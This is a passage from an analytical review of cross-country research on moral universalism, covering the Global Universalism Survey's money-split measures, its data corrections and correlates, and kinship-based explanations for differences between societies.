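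The two studies also sampled people differently. Gallup interviewed nationally representative samples, mostly by telephone but in person in India. Romano and colleagues recruited from online panels and matched participants to the population by age, gender and income, but matching can't make people who join panels typical of those who don't. The difference between these groups is probably larger in India or Nigeria than in Sweden, and it could explain some of the disagreement about India. Romano and colleagues suggest another reason their nations differed less than small-scale societies had in earlier experiments: dividing money between two other people is a different task from dividing it between oneself and someone else.

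To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same people both kinds of task with the same recipients. A three-way split could do much of this in one question. Suppose people divide $100 between themselves, a compatriot and a foreigner in proportion to the weight they put on each person's gains, with their own weight set at 1. Someone with weights of 0.9 for the compatriot and 0.3 for the foreigner would keep about $45 and give them $41 and $14. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would keep about $71 and give $21 and $7. Both would have a universalism score of 25, because the foreigner receives 25% of the money given away, but the first person is more generous. The method would fail for people who keep everything, and the exact weights depend on the assumption of logarithmic utility. But it would measure the level of altruism and its spread across recipients on the same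 scale, and comparing its scores with those from an ordinary split would show whether people who favour their compatriots for free still do so when it costs them money.

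## Comparing countries with the Global Universalism Survey

Before 2020, researchers had used split tasks in only a few countries, most of them rich and Western. In the Global Universalism Survey, 63,788 people did the same task in 60 countries that hold 85 percent of the world's population. Gallup interviewed them between September 2020 and February 2021, by telephone everywhere except India and Pakistan, where it interviewed them in person. Cappelen and colleagues sort the countries into 13 rich Western ones, 8 other rich ones such as Japan, Israel and South Korea, and 39 with low or middle incomes.

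### Three splits per person

Each respondent divided the money three times. In the first two splits, they divided it between a random stranger from their own country and someone closer to them, who was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion or someone of the same ethnic background. A random draw decided which two of these five groups each respondent was given. In the third split, everyone divided the money between a random person from their own country and a random person from anywhere in the world. After each answer, the interviewer read both amounts back and asked whether they were correct.

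The domestic score is the average percentage that a respondent gave the stranger in the first two splits. The foreign score is the percentage they gave the person from anywhere in the world in the third split. The composite score is the average of these two scores, so the single foreign question makes up half of it. For example, someone who gives the stranger 45 percent in both domestic splits and the person from anywhere in the world 15 percent has a composite score of 30, although their three answers average 35.

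The draw hardly affects individual scores in practice, even though respondents gave relatives about 22 percent more than they gave people of the same religion. In a 2022 working paper on the same survey, Enke and colleagues report that a domestic score adjusted for the draw correlates at 0.99 with the simple one. Interviewers in China could not ask about ethnic background, so the Chinese domestic score relies more on relatives, friends and neighbours, the groups people favour most. This probably lowers the score a little.

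The researchers scaled the $1,000 to national income, which made it $200 in Ecuador and $50 in Zimbabwe. They rounded each sum down to its first digit, so a calculated 1,900 would have become 1,000. The conversion is crude, but the scores depend on percentages and the money was imaginary.

A larger concern is that some of the phone samples were far more educated than the populations they represent. About 60 percent of respondents in Thailand and 58 percent in Vietnam had a college education. Gallup weights the answers to match each country's population by age and gender, and by education or social status where it has reliable figures. But weighting can't correct for differences between the less educated people who answered and those who didn't. In Vietnam, nearly half of the respondents also left at least one split unanswered, so its average deserves less confidence than most.

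### What people think is morally right

People who favour a friend may believe they ought to, or they may think an equal split would be right and favour the friend anyway. To find out which, the researchers randomly assigned half the respondents to questions that began "If you were to do what you think is morally right". The other half heard the ordinary wording and gave the closer person 63.4 percent on average. The moral wording lowered this by only 0.6 percentage points. If everyone had thought an equal split was right and answered that way, the drop would have been 13.4 points.

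Most people who favour their own group evidently do not think this is wrong. The survey also asked half of those who heard the moral wording to assume that both recipients were "equally good people", in case respondents gave their own group more because they thought its members deserved it. This instruction made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

In the first version of the study, from June 2022, Cappelen and colleagues concluded that variation in universalism "almost entirely" reflects different moral views, but they attributed only about 70 percent of the age and gender differences to such views. They were more careful in the published article, where they wrote that moral considerations are the main reason for favouritism but not the only one.

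Even that rests on comparing two groups, since no respondent heard both wordings. Some may have missed the extra phrase over the telephone, and others may have decided that whatever they would do anyway was right. Asking the same people both questions a few weeks apart would show how many fall short of their own standard.

### Answers that favoured the stranger

In 20,338 of the 184,950 decisions, or 11 percent, respondents gave more to the stranger than to the closer person. Cappelen and colleagues suspect that in many of these cases the respondent or the interviewer swapped the two amounts, though a few people may really prefer strangers to their own relatives.

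Their main evidence comes from a Gallup question about whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. Among people who gave the stranger up to half of the money, those who gave more were more likely to have helped a stranger. Among people who gave over half, those who gave more were less likely to have done so. We would expect this if many of the people recorded as giving a stranger 90 percent had meant to give 10.

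Enke and colleagues had found a similar reversal with age. When respondents gave the closer person at least half, older ones gave slightly more than younger ones (a correlation of 0.071). When they gave the closer person at most half, older ones gave slightly less (−0.045). People who consistently favoured strangers also tended to be older, poorer and less educated, and their answers were concentrated in certain parts of the sample. These patterns suggest confusion or problems with particular interviewers or languages.

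The researchers therefore reversed the suspicious answers of respondents who never gave the more distant person less than half and who gave that person more than half in at least half of their splits. The table applies this rule to three invented respondents.

| | Percent to stranger, first domestic split | Second domestic split | Foreign split | Composite score before | Composite score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
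| Asha | 100 | 50 | 80 | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Ben | 100 | 40 | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| Carla | 60 | 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

The rule changed the answers of 4,328 people, or 6.8 percent of the sample. Most commonly, these people had given everything to the more distant person every time, which is hard to accept as sincere. The rule did not change about 10,000 decisions that favoured the stranger. A 10-point difference in one answer puts Asha and Ben at opposite ends of the scale, which shows how arbitrary the boundary can be.

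The reversals in the data could also arise without anyone swapping amounts. If confused people seldom choose an even split and rarely help strangers, they would turn up at both extremes, and helping would be most common in the middle. Interviewers were supposed to read the answers back, so it is also odd that so many swaps went uncorrected. Perhaps some interviewers skipped this step, or respondents agreed without listening.

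If those answers were meaningless rather than reversed, the right remedy would be to drop them. But dropping only people who favoured strangers would lower the average, because some of those who favoured their own group were presumably just as confused. Cappelen and colleagues therefore tried dropping respondents in pairs, matching each suspicious respondent with a randomly chosen person from the same country whose score was equally far from 50 on the other side. For example, if they dropped someone with a score of 90, they also dropped someone with a score of 10. The results were almost identical.

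The researchers also repeated every analysis with the raw answers. Only one main finding changed much. The link between universalism and how long people had lived under democracy was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to extreme scores in the uncorrected data. Their preregistered plan did not mention recoding, but they have published both versions of the answers so that others can check. They advise against similar corrections in future surveys without unambiguous evidence of what respondents meant. A better safeguard would be to ask half of the respondents how much they would give the stranger and the other half how much they would give the closer person. Researchers could then compare the average split in the two groups to measure how much confusion there was before analysing anything else.

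### Differences between people and between countries

About 26 percent of respondents split the money equally every time, and 17 percent gave the more distant person no more than a fifth of it overall. Respondents favoured relatives most in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends second most in 42. Countries therefore differ much more in how strongly people favour their own groups than in which groups they favour.

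China, India and Israel have the lowest average composite scores, at about 26, and Ethiopia has the highest, at about 46. Scores are relatively high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and low in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe. Countries in the same region can still differ widely. Uganda has the fifth-lowest score in the survey, although most sub-Saharan countries rank high, and Morocco is near the top while neighbouring Algeria is near the bottom. Germany and France both score lower than Iraq.

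Differences between countries explain 8.4 percent of the variation in individual scores. We can estimate from this figure and the published spread of the domestic and foreign averages that the standard deviation is about 4 points between countries and 14 points among people in the same country. If one country averages 4 points higher than another and scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the first will outscore a random person from the second only about 58 percent of the time. Even for Ethiopia and China, that probability is about 84 percent.

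Nationality probably matters more than this, because a score based on three answers is very noisy. If half of the variation within countries were noise, nationality would explain about 15 percent of the remaining variation, so it would still be a poor predictor for any one person.

A country's exact rank is uncertain. With about 1,000 respondents each, two countries can differ by 1.2 points through chance alone, and the survey weights and the clustering of the sample widen that margin. Neighboring countries in the ranking are only about a third of a point apart on average. It is safe to say that people in Ethiopia split more evenly than people in China, but a country in the middle could easily move up or down several places if Gallup repeated the survey.

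A country's composite score can also hide a large difference between its domestic and foreign scores. The two correlate at only 0.32 across people and 0.48 across countries. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East divide money more evenly between their own groups and other compatriots than between compatriots and foreigners, while Western Europeans divide it particularly evenly between compatriots and foreigners.

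### Age, gender, education and city life

Before they saw the data, Cappelen and colleagues predicted from Western studies that young people, women, graduates and city dwellers would score higher and that richer and religious people would score lower. The table shows Enke and colleagues' estimates of the difference in composite scores between people with and without each characteristic. All comparisons are between people in the same country.

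| Characteristic | All countries | Rich Western | Other rich | Low and middle income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older than the national median | −1.9 | −2.4 | −2.2 | −1.7 |
| Male | −2.1 | −1.7 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Top 40 percent by income | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| College education | −0.7 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| Lives in a large city | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Has a religion | −1.2 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

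The predictions about age and gender hold in all three groups. Someone aged 80 scores on average 4.7 points lower than someone aged 20. Graduates score higher only in the rich West, and in poorer countries they score clearly lower. People in large cities also tend to score lower in poorer countries, but not in rich countries outside the West. The estimate there matches the Western estimate but is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

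These results undermine the common view that education itself makes people more universalist. If it did, the effect should also appear outside the West, unless Western schools and universities teach something that others do not. Or different kinds of people may go to university in rich and poor countries. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and the differences are small compared with the 14-point spread within countries.

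The weak link with religion in poorer countries is harder to interpret. In Ethiopia, Ghana and Pakistan, for example, at least 99 percent of respondents said they had a religion, so there were almost no nonreligious respondents to compare them with.

### Political views

Each respondent also rated two of six political statements on a scale from 1 to 4. The table, again based on estimates by Enke and colleagues, shows how much more strongly people with a score of 50 supported each position than people with a score of 0.

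| Position | Rich Western | Other rich | Low and middle income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should reduce inequality | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| It should not put its own poor before the poor elsewhere | +0.37 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| It should not put the national environment before the global one | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| There are not too many immigrants in the local area | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.07 |
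| There are not too many immigrants in the country | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| Government should not focus on a strong military | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.01 |

In rich Western countries, universalists lean left on all six questions. In other rich countries, most of these links are about half as strong or weaker, but the link with military spending is equally strong. In low- and middle-income countries, only the links with the global poor and the global environment are statistically significant in the predicted direction. These two questions most resemble the foreign split, since both are about whether the government should put its own country first. So there is evidence in all three groups that people who favour compatriots with their own money want the government to do the same, but the wider link between universalism and left-wing politics is mostly Western.

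The domestic and foreign scores also predict different views. When the researchers included both scores in the same analysis, support for reducing inequality within the country was associated with the domestic score but not the foreign one. Views on foreign poverty and the military were associated mainly with the foreign score. This is good evidence that the two scores measure partly different things.

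An earlier study of ideology by Enke and colleagues examined the Western pattern in more detail. In Western countries, support for welfare, environmental protection, affirmative action and foreign aid tends to go together, and so does support for the military, the police and border control. Somebody who wants more redistribution has no obvious reason to also want a smaller army. The researchers proposed that the first set of policies mostly helps socially distant people, while the second protects the in-group.

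Researchers asked 11,000 respondents in five rich Western countries how much the government should spend in eight areas. Universalists wanted more spending in some of these areas and less in others, and the pattern was similar in all five countries. The researchers estimated that the average correlation between people's policy views would be 25 percent lower if everyone were equally universalist, but that removing differences in income, wealth or education would not change it.

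Enke and colleagues tested whether people's policy views depend on how universalist a policy is or whether people simply copy their party's positions. They described the same kind of policy in more and less universalist forms. For example, local tax revenue funded welfare payments either across the whole country or only in the community that had raised it. People on the right were less supportive of national redistribution than people on the left, but just as likely to support local redistribution. Someone following party slogans about "redistribution" would have no reason to distinguish between the two. The pattern was the same for environmental protection.

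That study also covered Brazil and South Korea, where universalism predicted policy views less well. The global survey suggests that these two countries were closer to the norm than the five Western countries in the study. One explanation is that Western politicians campaign more on questions of "us" and "them", so voters connect their loyalties to their policy views. Another is that people elsewhere judge policies mainly on other grounds. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, Enke and colleagues write that universalism and policy views influence each other, but the survey measured both at the same time, so it can't show whether either one influences the other.

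Careless answers in poorer countries could also have weakened the links there. The researchers' best evidence against this is that age, gender and helping strangers are related to the score about equally strongly in rich and poor countries. More careless answers in poorer countries should have weakened these relationships too.

### Helping strangers and trusting them

Within countries, people with a score of 50 were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people with a score of 0. Across countries, the average score has a correlation of 0.36 with the share of people who had helped a stranger.

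Cappelen and colleagues present this as a check on the measure. But they also used the helping question to justify reversing some of the answers, and reversing answers that ran against the expected relationship with helping was bound to strengthen the overall link. The problem is less serious than it sounds, because the 2022 working paper had already applied the same rule to the same number of people and defended it with other evidence. The link also appeared among the large majority who gave the stranger no more than half, and the researchers did not reverse most of that group's answers.

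Another reason the check is loose is that helping strangers also depends on how much people care about others overall. It would be better to also ask whether people had recently helped a friend.

The trust data come from the World Values Survey, which interviewed a different set of people. Countries with higher composite scores have a smaller gap between in-group and out-group trust. The correlation is −0.41, or −0.64 among countries with the same income per person.

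A wish to look good could plausibly produce this correlation, although Cappelen and colleagues find it hard to imagine how. In a country where people admire openness to outsiders, some respondents may split money evenly and say they trust foreigners to make a good impression, whatever they privately feel. The correlation is still good evidence that the scores reflect something real about a country, but that might be its public norms as much as its people's private preferences.

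### Why richer countries do not score higher

Across countries in the Global Universalism Survey, the composite universalism score falls slightly as income per person rises, with a correlation of −0.24 (p = 0.07). The domestic score accounts for all of this decline (−0.43), since the foreign score is unrelated to income (−0.01). The survey therefore does not support the argument, made by Joseph Henrich and other researchers in cultural psychology, that people in rich Western countries are unusually universalist.

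With 60 countries, a correlation of −0.24 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.47 to 0.01. This almost rules out the strong positive relationship that Henrich's view would suggest, but it is only weak evidence that wealthier countries are less universalist. The evidence for a negative relationship is stronger when only domestic splits are considered.

The high scores of many African countries explain only part of the pattern. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne's objection about large in-groups can't explain these scores. With ethnic groups, dilution should raise scores most in countries where nearly everyone shares the same background, such as Japan or Poland, and least in countries as diverse as Nigeria or Zambia, so the African scores might stand out even more without it.

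Age probably matters more. Richer countries have older populations, and older people score lower almost everywhere. Scores fall by 4.7 points over 60 years of age, so a country whose adults are on average 15 years older should score about 1.2 points lower. The correlation with income implies that two countries two standard deviations apart in income differ by only about 2 points, so age could account for half of the difference or more. The domestic score differs by nearly 4 points across the same income gap, and age would explain less than half of that. Researchers could easily check this by comparing people of the same age across countries.

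The same pattern could appear if more people in poorer countries say "half each" because it is the easiest answer to give over the telephone. They would then look more universalist than they are. The researchers' checks on data quality are less helpful here. For example, domestic and foreign scores correlate about equally in rich and poor countries, which counts against random answers but not against a habit of saying "half", because someone who always says it is also consistent. A future survey could measure this habit by including a split between two random compatriots in which equal shares waste some of the money, as Enke and colleagues did in the United States.

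Henrich's expectation may also be right about trust and wrong about altruism. Cappelen and colleagues do not report how the trust gap varies with income, but we can work it out approximately from the correlations they do report. The formula for a correlation that holds a third quantity constant is

r(U,T | Y) = [r(U,T) − r(U,Y) × r(T,Y)] / √[(1 − r(U,Y)²) × (1 − r(T,Y)²)]

where U is the universalism score, T is the trust gap and Y is the logarithm of income per person. With −0.64 on the left, −0.41 for r(U,T) and −0.24 for r(U,Y), the unknown r(T,Y) comes to about −0.5. (The equation has a second solution near +0.96, which would contradict Delhey and colleagues' finding that the radius of trust is wider in rich countries.) The result is rough because not every country in the survey has trust data.

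People in richer countries thus seem to trust outsiders nearly as much as insiders, but are no more willing than people in poorer countries to divide money evenly between them. This is possible because trust depends partly on whether courts and police punish cheats. A Norwegian can rely on a stranger's honesty without caring about that stranger as much as a friend. Courts and police don't matter when people divide money, because the stranger has no opportunity to cheat. Studies that inferred universalism from trust in strangers may therefore have measured the effect of good institutions rather than impartial concern.

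## Kinship structure and universalism

National income does not explain why people in China leave strangers about a quarter of the money while people in Ethiopia leave them nearly half. Some economists and anthropologists look for the answer in the family. Their argument has four steps:

1. People depend on help that no contract guarantees, such as extra hands at harvest or defenders for a field, and everyone is tempted to accept help without returning it.
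2. Where large extended families provide this help, people deal mainly with relatives they will meet again. Loyalty, public shame and revenge discourage cheating, and fairness to strangers earns little because people have few dealings with them.
3. Where families are small, people have to work and trade with non-relatives. They do better if they follow rules that cover everyone, feel guilty even when nobody is watching, and punish wrongs done to others.
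4. Parents teach their children the values that pay, and those values can outlast the conditions that made them useful.

Kinship tightness is how strongly a society's traditional family rules bind people into large extended families or clans. Hunter-gatherers often live with non-relatives and change groups easily, which suggests that clans are not the original human condition. *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* reports looser kinship among ethnic groups that relied more on hunting and gathering (a correlation of −0.37). Farming and herding need many workers in one place, which may have favoured extended families. Disease may also have favoured them, since people who deal mainly with nearby relatives travel less and so risk fewer infections. Together, the local climate's suitability for malaria and a group's reliance on hunting and gathering account for almost a quarter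 of the variation in kinship tightness.

### How family size could change what parents teach

Enke's model builds on Tabellini's circle of players, but distance now measures how distantly two people are related and runs from 0 to 1. Players choose whom to play with, and distant partners bring larger gains because their skills differ more. A player gives someone outside the family the altruism weight

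weight = γ × [1 − d × (1 − u)]

where γ is the player's general altruism, d is the distance, and u is how universalist the player is, from 0 to 1. Family members get the full weight γ. At the start, the societies differ only in how far the family extends.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and cheating always raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the partner's by 3. A player then cooperates if the weight on the partner is at least a third. In the tight society, people treat everyone up to a distance of 0.4 as family, while in the loose society they treat nobody this way.

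| Universalism (u) | Greatest distance of cooperation, loose society | Greatest distance of cooperation, tight society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With no universalism, the tight-kinship society cooperates more widely than the loose one. But raising universalism (u) from 0 to 0.2 extends cooperation by 0.08 in the loose society and by only 0.02 in the tight one. Parents can raise their children's universalism only a little at a time, and doing so takes effort, so this larger initial gain gives parents in the loose society more reason to start. Each further increase brings a larger benefit than the last. When industrialisation makes distant partners more valuable, parents in the tight society start too, but by then their society is much less universalist than the loose one.

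In the model, parents make their children more universalist by teaching them to believe in a god who punishes wrongdoing. The members of a society have to change together, because distant partners would still refuse to cooperate with a lone universalist from a tight society.

Raising u in Enke's model increases the weight on distant people without reducing anybody else's. The model's universalists therefore have more concern for others overall, like Tabellini's "good" players, although Enke describes u as measuring only how concern is spread.

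### Scoring a society's kinship

The kinship scores come from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a collection of anthropological records begun by George Peter Murdock. The extended version covers 1,311 ethnic groups, and the average record describes life around 1900. Enke scores each group's family rules on four yes-or-no questions and averages the answers. An invented people called the Sarn would score as follows.

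| Question | The Sarn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Do people live in extended families? | Yes, brothers share a compound with their wives and children | 1 |
| Must a couple live with the husband's or the wife's group? | Yes, with the husband's | 1 |
| Do people trace descent through only one parent's line? | No, through both | 0 |
| Do clans live together in their own villages or quarters? | No | 0 |

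The Sarn's kinship tightness is 2/4, or 0.5. Enke accepts groups with one missing answer, so if no ethnographer had recorded whether the Sarn had clans, they would score 2/3, or 0.67. The article's text gives a 1 to nuclear families and to descent through both parents, so anyone rebuilding the index has to reverse these two variables before averaging.

Other researchers could reasonably build a kinship index from different questions. The working-paper version of *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* also included cousin marriage and polygamy, which Enke's published index omits. Of the published index's four parts, descent and clans predict moral values most consistently.

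To score today's countries, Enke averages the scores from two methods. The first matches each language spoken today to the historical group with the closest language. If 80 percent of a country's people speak the Sarn's language and the rest speak that of a group that scores 1, the country scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The second method averages the scores of the ethnic groups within each country's present borders, then adjusts for migration using estimates of where each population's ancestors came from. If this gave the same country 0.7, its final score would be 0.65. Enke uses a method only if it covers at least 80 percent of the population.

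For comparisons within countries, Enke matches respondents' own ethnic groups to the *Atlas* where the survey describes them precisely enough, which it does for 45,958 people in 111 groups and 41 countries. Migrants get the score of the country where they or their parents were born, so a migrant from a minority with unusual family rules gets the wrong score. Four yes-or-no answers about life a century ago are also a crude guide to families today. If these errors are random, they make kinship look less important than it is.

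### Values, trust, shame and punishment

In the historical records, people in tight-kinship societies put more weight on loyalty to the local community (83 groups). They also distinguished more sharply between violence against outsiders and violence against their own members (61 groups). They were less likely to believe in a moralising god (776 groups), as the model predicts.

The table shows the estimated difference, in standard deviations, between a society with a kinship tightness score of 1 and one with a score of 0 in modern data. The comparisons of ethnic groups and of migrants are between people living in the same country.

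| What is higher where kinship is tighter | Comparison | Sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group trust minus out-group trust | Countries | 72 countries | 1.46 |
| In-group trust minus out-group trust | Ethnic groups | 21,813 people | 0.40 |
| Communal values relative to universalist ones | Migrants | 28,432 people | 0.37 |
| Shame relative to guilt | Students in different countries | 2,626 people | 0.27 |
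| Google searches for "shame" relative to "guilt" | Countries sharing a language | 72 country-language pairs | 0.79 |
| Revenge relative to punishing on others' behalf | Countries | 74 countries | 1.20 |
| Revenge relative to punishing on others' behalf | Migrants | 2,289 people | 0.31 |

The differences between countries look much larger partly because they are measured in standard deviations of country averages, which vary less than individuals do. If country averages are a quarter as spread out as individuals, a difference of 1.2 country-level standard deviations equals 0.3 individual-level ones. Even a difference of 0.40 individual-level standard deviations leaves a great deal of overlap, since a random person from the tightest kind of group would have a wider trust gap than a random person from the loosest kind only about 61 percent of the time.

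The trust results fit the theory well. Where kinship is tighter, people trust relatives and neighbours more but everyone else less, and the negative association is stronger for more distant groups. The lower trust extends even to "people you know personally", whom researchers usually count as part of the in-group.

The migrant comparison is the best evidence on values because the migrants now live under the same laws and institutions. But they chose to leave, and people who leave a clan society may already have been less attached to it, which would make the measured difference too small. The main estimates also don't control for how rich the country of origin was. Migrants from tight-kinship countries may have brought habits formed by poverty or corrupt courts as well as by family life.

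The evidence on shame is the weakest. Students reported how long and how intensely they had felt each emotion, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after controls for the country's history of hunting and gathering and the age of its records. The link is clearer in the Google search data, but some searches for "shame" may be for a film rather than the emotion.

The punishment questions measure how willing people are to accept a loss to punish someone who treats them unfairly, or who treats "others" unfairly. Someone who would punish on behalf of others may be thinking of a sister or a stranger. Naming a stranger as the victim would make the second question a better test of universalism.

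### The medieval Church and cousin marriage

In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) attribute the loosening of kinship ties in Western Europe to the Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church. From late antiquity, it discouraged or banned marriage between relatives, polygamy, arranged marriage and legal adoption, and it often required newly married couples to set up their own households. Families without legitimate heirs died out. According to Fuentes's (2022) summary of Joseph Henrich's account, people came to rely on the Church instead of their kin, which allowed impersonal markets to develop.

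The marriage bans eventually reached sixth cousins. If every couple has two children who marry outside the family, a person has 4 first cousins but 4,096 sixth cousins. A strict reading of the bans would have ruled out marriage to nearly every neighbour in a medieval village.

Schulz and colleagues calculated how long each country's population had ancestors living under the Western Church, and compared this with 17 psychological measures. Longer exposure correlated with a more individualistic and impersonal psychology overall (r = 0.63). After controlling for geographical features such as latitude and soil quality, they found that another 500 years under the Church was associated with a difference of 0.8 to 1.15 standard deviations in several measures, including a narrower gap between in-group and out-group trust. Tighter kinship predicted the opposite pattern. The researchers measured kinship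 by rates of cousin marriage and by an index that, unlike Enke's published one, includes cousin marriage and polygamy.

Only three of the 17 measures directly set someone's own people against outsiders or a general rule: the trust gap, the passenger's dilemma, and executives' reports of how often senior jobs go to relatives. Most of the others concern individualism, obedience or honesty, which are less direct evidence of universalism because someone can think independently and still give a friend $900 of the $1,000.

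The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, was also Christian, but it never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage and enforced its marriage rules less eagerly. Exposure to the Eastern Church had no clear link with psychology once the researchers held geography constant. We would expect this if the marriage rules mattered more than Christian belief. But relatively few countries had an Orthodox past, and many of them later had communist governments, which could also have affected how much people trust strangers.

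Schulz and colleagues also compared regions within the same European countries, using the spread of bishoprics between 550 and 1500 to date the Church's arrival in 440 regions. Regions with longer exposure had looser kinship, and their people were more individualistic, less conformist and more inclined towards fairness and trust. They found a similar pattern among the adult children of immigrants to Europe, depending on where their parents came from. These comparisons rule out many national differences as explanations. However, the researchers used the old trust question about "most people", which doesn't measure the radius of trust.

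A bishopric could also bring schools, courts, trade and closer contact with rulers, any of which might have made people more trusting. The researchers accept that the Church may have influenced psychology in other ways, and that the causal claim is hard to establish without a natural experiment. It is also unclear how well anyone could enforce a ban on marrying sixth cousins, since few people know who their sixth cousins are. The Church narrowed the ban to third cousins and closer relatives in 1215, and often allowed exceptions.

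Researchers also disagree about whether loose kinship or Christianity came first. Schulz and colleagues say that most European populations had clans, polygamy and cousin marriage before the Church intervened and loosened kinship. In Enke's model, loose kinship comes first and makes moralising religion worth teaching. Enke notes that extended families played a relatively small role in ancient Rome, and that most Western European ethnic groups converted to Christianity early and readily. Both accounts could be true in different places, since Roman cities and Germanic villages may have had very different families. But if the Church spread fastest where kinship was already loose, long exposure to it would predict loose kinship today even if its marriage bans had no effect. To settle this, historians would need evidence of family structure in each region from before its first bishop arrived.

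### Kinship and the splits in 60 countries

Neither study had data on how people divide money between their own group and strangers. Cappelen and colleagues could compare both kinds of kinship measure directly with the composite score from the Global Universalism Survey.

| Measure of kinship | Correlation with universalism | Holding income per person constant |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship tightness in the past | −0.18 (p = 0.17) | −0.42 |
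| Cousin marriage today (logarithm) | −0.32 | −0.44 |

All four correlations are in the direction the theory predicts. But without the adjustment for income, the correlation with kinship tightness is too weak to distinguish from chance (95 percent confidence interval about −0.42 to 0.08).

Holding income constant strengthens the correlation between kinship tightness and universalism from −0.18 to −0.42. Since universalism has a correlation of −0.24 with income, this change implies a correlation of about −0.6 between kinship tightness and income. Countries with tight kinship tend to be poor, and poor countries score slightly higher on universalism, which partly hides the negative association between tight kinship and universalism. A country whose kinship is one standard deviation tighter scores about 0.7 points lower on universalism, or about 2 points lower with income held constant. Both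 differences are small compared with the 14-point spread among people in the same country.

The better estimate depends on how income is related to kinship and universalism. If poorer countries score higher on universalism for reasons unrelated to kinship, such as having younger populations, then not adjusting for income hides part of the effect of kinship, and −0.42 is the better guide. But Enke argues that tight kinship keeps countries poorer under modern conditions. In historical data, tight kinship had no clear link with population density until the Industrial Revolution, when a strong negative link appeared. If he is right, and poverty somehow makes people more universalist, then holding income constant removes part of the effect of kinship, and the total effect would be closer to −0.18.

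Holding income constant can also create a link where none exists. Suppose that dense settlement in the past made some countries richer and less universalist, while tight kinship made countries poorer and had no effect on universalism. If two countries are now equally rich, the one with tighter kinship probably also had denser settlement, which offset the effect of kinship on its income. That country would tend to score lower on universalism, but not because of kinship. A researcher should therefore report the correlation with and without the control and explain the reason for the control, because a stronger correlation is not necessarily more accurate.

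Uneven coverage of sub-Saharan Africa probably explains much of the difference between the two raw correlations. Cappelen and colleagues' charts cover 59 countries for kinship tightness, including all 11 sub-Saharan countries in the study. For cousin marriage they cover only about 41, and Nigeria and South Africa are the only two from the region. Many African societies have tight kinship but relatively high universalism scores, which weakens the correlation for kinship tightness but hardly affects the one for cousin marriage. The two measures also capture different customs, since many clans forbid their members to marry each other. Calculating both correlations for the same 41 countries would show how much of the difference comes from the sample.

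Africa is also a problem for the theory. Enke's results on values and trust remain similar without African societies, but a theory of kinship that applies everywhere should also explain why so many people from African clan societies divide money fairly evenly. They may do so out of a habit of saying "half each", or because clans in some places also have strong traditions of hospitality to strangers.

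Trust and altruism may respond to kinship differently. Across countries, kinship tightness has a correlation of about 0.48 with the trust gap, far stronger than its raw correlation with the splits. If the trust gap has a correlation of −0.5 with income, as estimated earlier, holding income constant would reduce the 0.48 to about 0.26. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different sets of countries. Still, adjusting for income seems to weaken the link with trust and strengthen the link with altruism, which suggests that some of the trust result reflects courts and wealth instead of family values.

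### Related societies are not separate tests

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented correlations between marriage and descent customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies had developed their customs independently. If one people had both clans and a code of revenge, and its descendants settled twenty territories, a researcher would find twenty societies with both customs, but they would provide little more evidence that the customs are linked than one society would.

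The same problem affects modern studies of kinship. In the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a group's kinship tightness has a correlation of 0.66 with the average of its neighbours within 500 kilometres. A standard formula shows how much information this could remove when countries fall into regions of equal size:

effective number of countries = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r₁ × r₂]

where n is the number of countries, m is the number in each region, and r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between neighbours in kinship and in universalism. With 60 countries in ten regions, an r₁ of 0.66 and an r₂ of 0.5, the result is 60 / 2.65, or about 23. With income held constant, a correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be statistically significant among 60 independent countries, but about 0.43 among 23. The −0.42 for kinship tightness would then just miss the threshold. The value of r₂ is invented, but Cappelen and colleagues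 could estimate it from their data and repeat the test.

Schulz and colleagues address the problem by allowing for geographical closeness and shared ancestry when they calculate uncertainty, and they report that their results are generally robust. Enke groups ethnic groups with related languages together, which reduces 1,246 groups to 117 clusters. These corrections make the margins of error more accurate, but they don't remove the bias that arises when related societies inherited both their family rules and their values from common ancestors.

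Enke also compares neighbouring ethnic groups in the same country that differ in kinship tightness. Among these groups, tight kinship still goes with less belief in moralising gods and more village-level government, but the link with weaker government above the local level disappears. This comparison is much stricter, although neighbours that differ in kinship may also differ in language or in when they arrived. There were too few records to repeat it for loyalty or favouritism, the values that matter most for universalism.

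The Global Universalism Survey could provide a better test. It includes 2,741 first-generation migrants, so researchers could compare migrants who live in the same country but were born in countries with different levels of kinship tightness. The sample is probably large enough, since Enke found a difference in punishment with fewer migrants. The theory also predicts that kinship tightness matters most when the closer person is a relative and less when that person only shares the respondent's religion. If it mattered equally in both cases, something broader than the family would be the more likely explanation.

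## Farming, religion, markets and democracy as explanations

Conditions other than family structure could also decide whether people gain more from standing by their neighbours or from dealing fairly with strangers. In a review of this research, Enke describes an emerging consensus that universalism partly depends on the kind of cooperation people need to make a living. Irrigation, herding and trade each require a different kind. Religion and democracy could also change how people see outsiders, whatever their livelihood.

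Cappelen and colleagues compared countries' composite scores in the Global Universalism Survey with three of these conditions.

| Condition | Correlation with universalism | Holding income per person constant |
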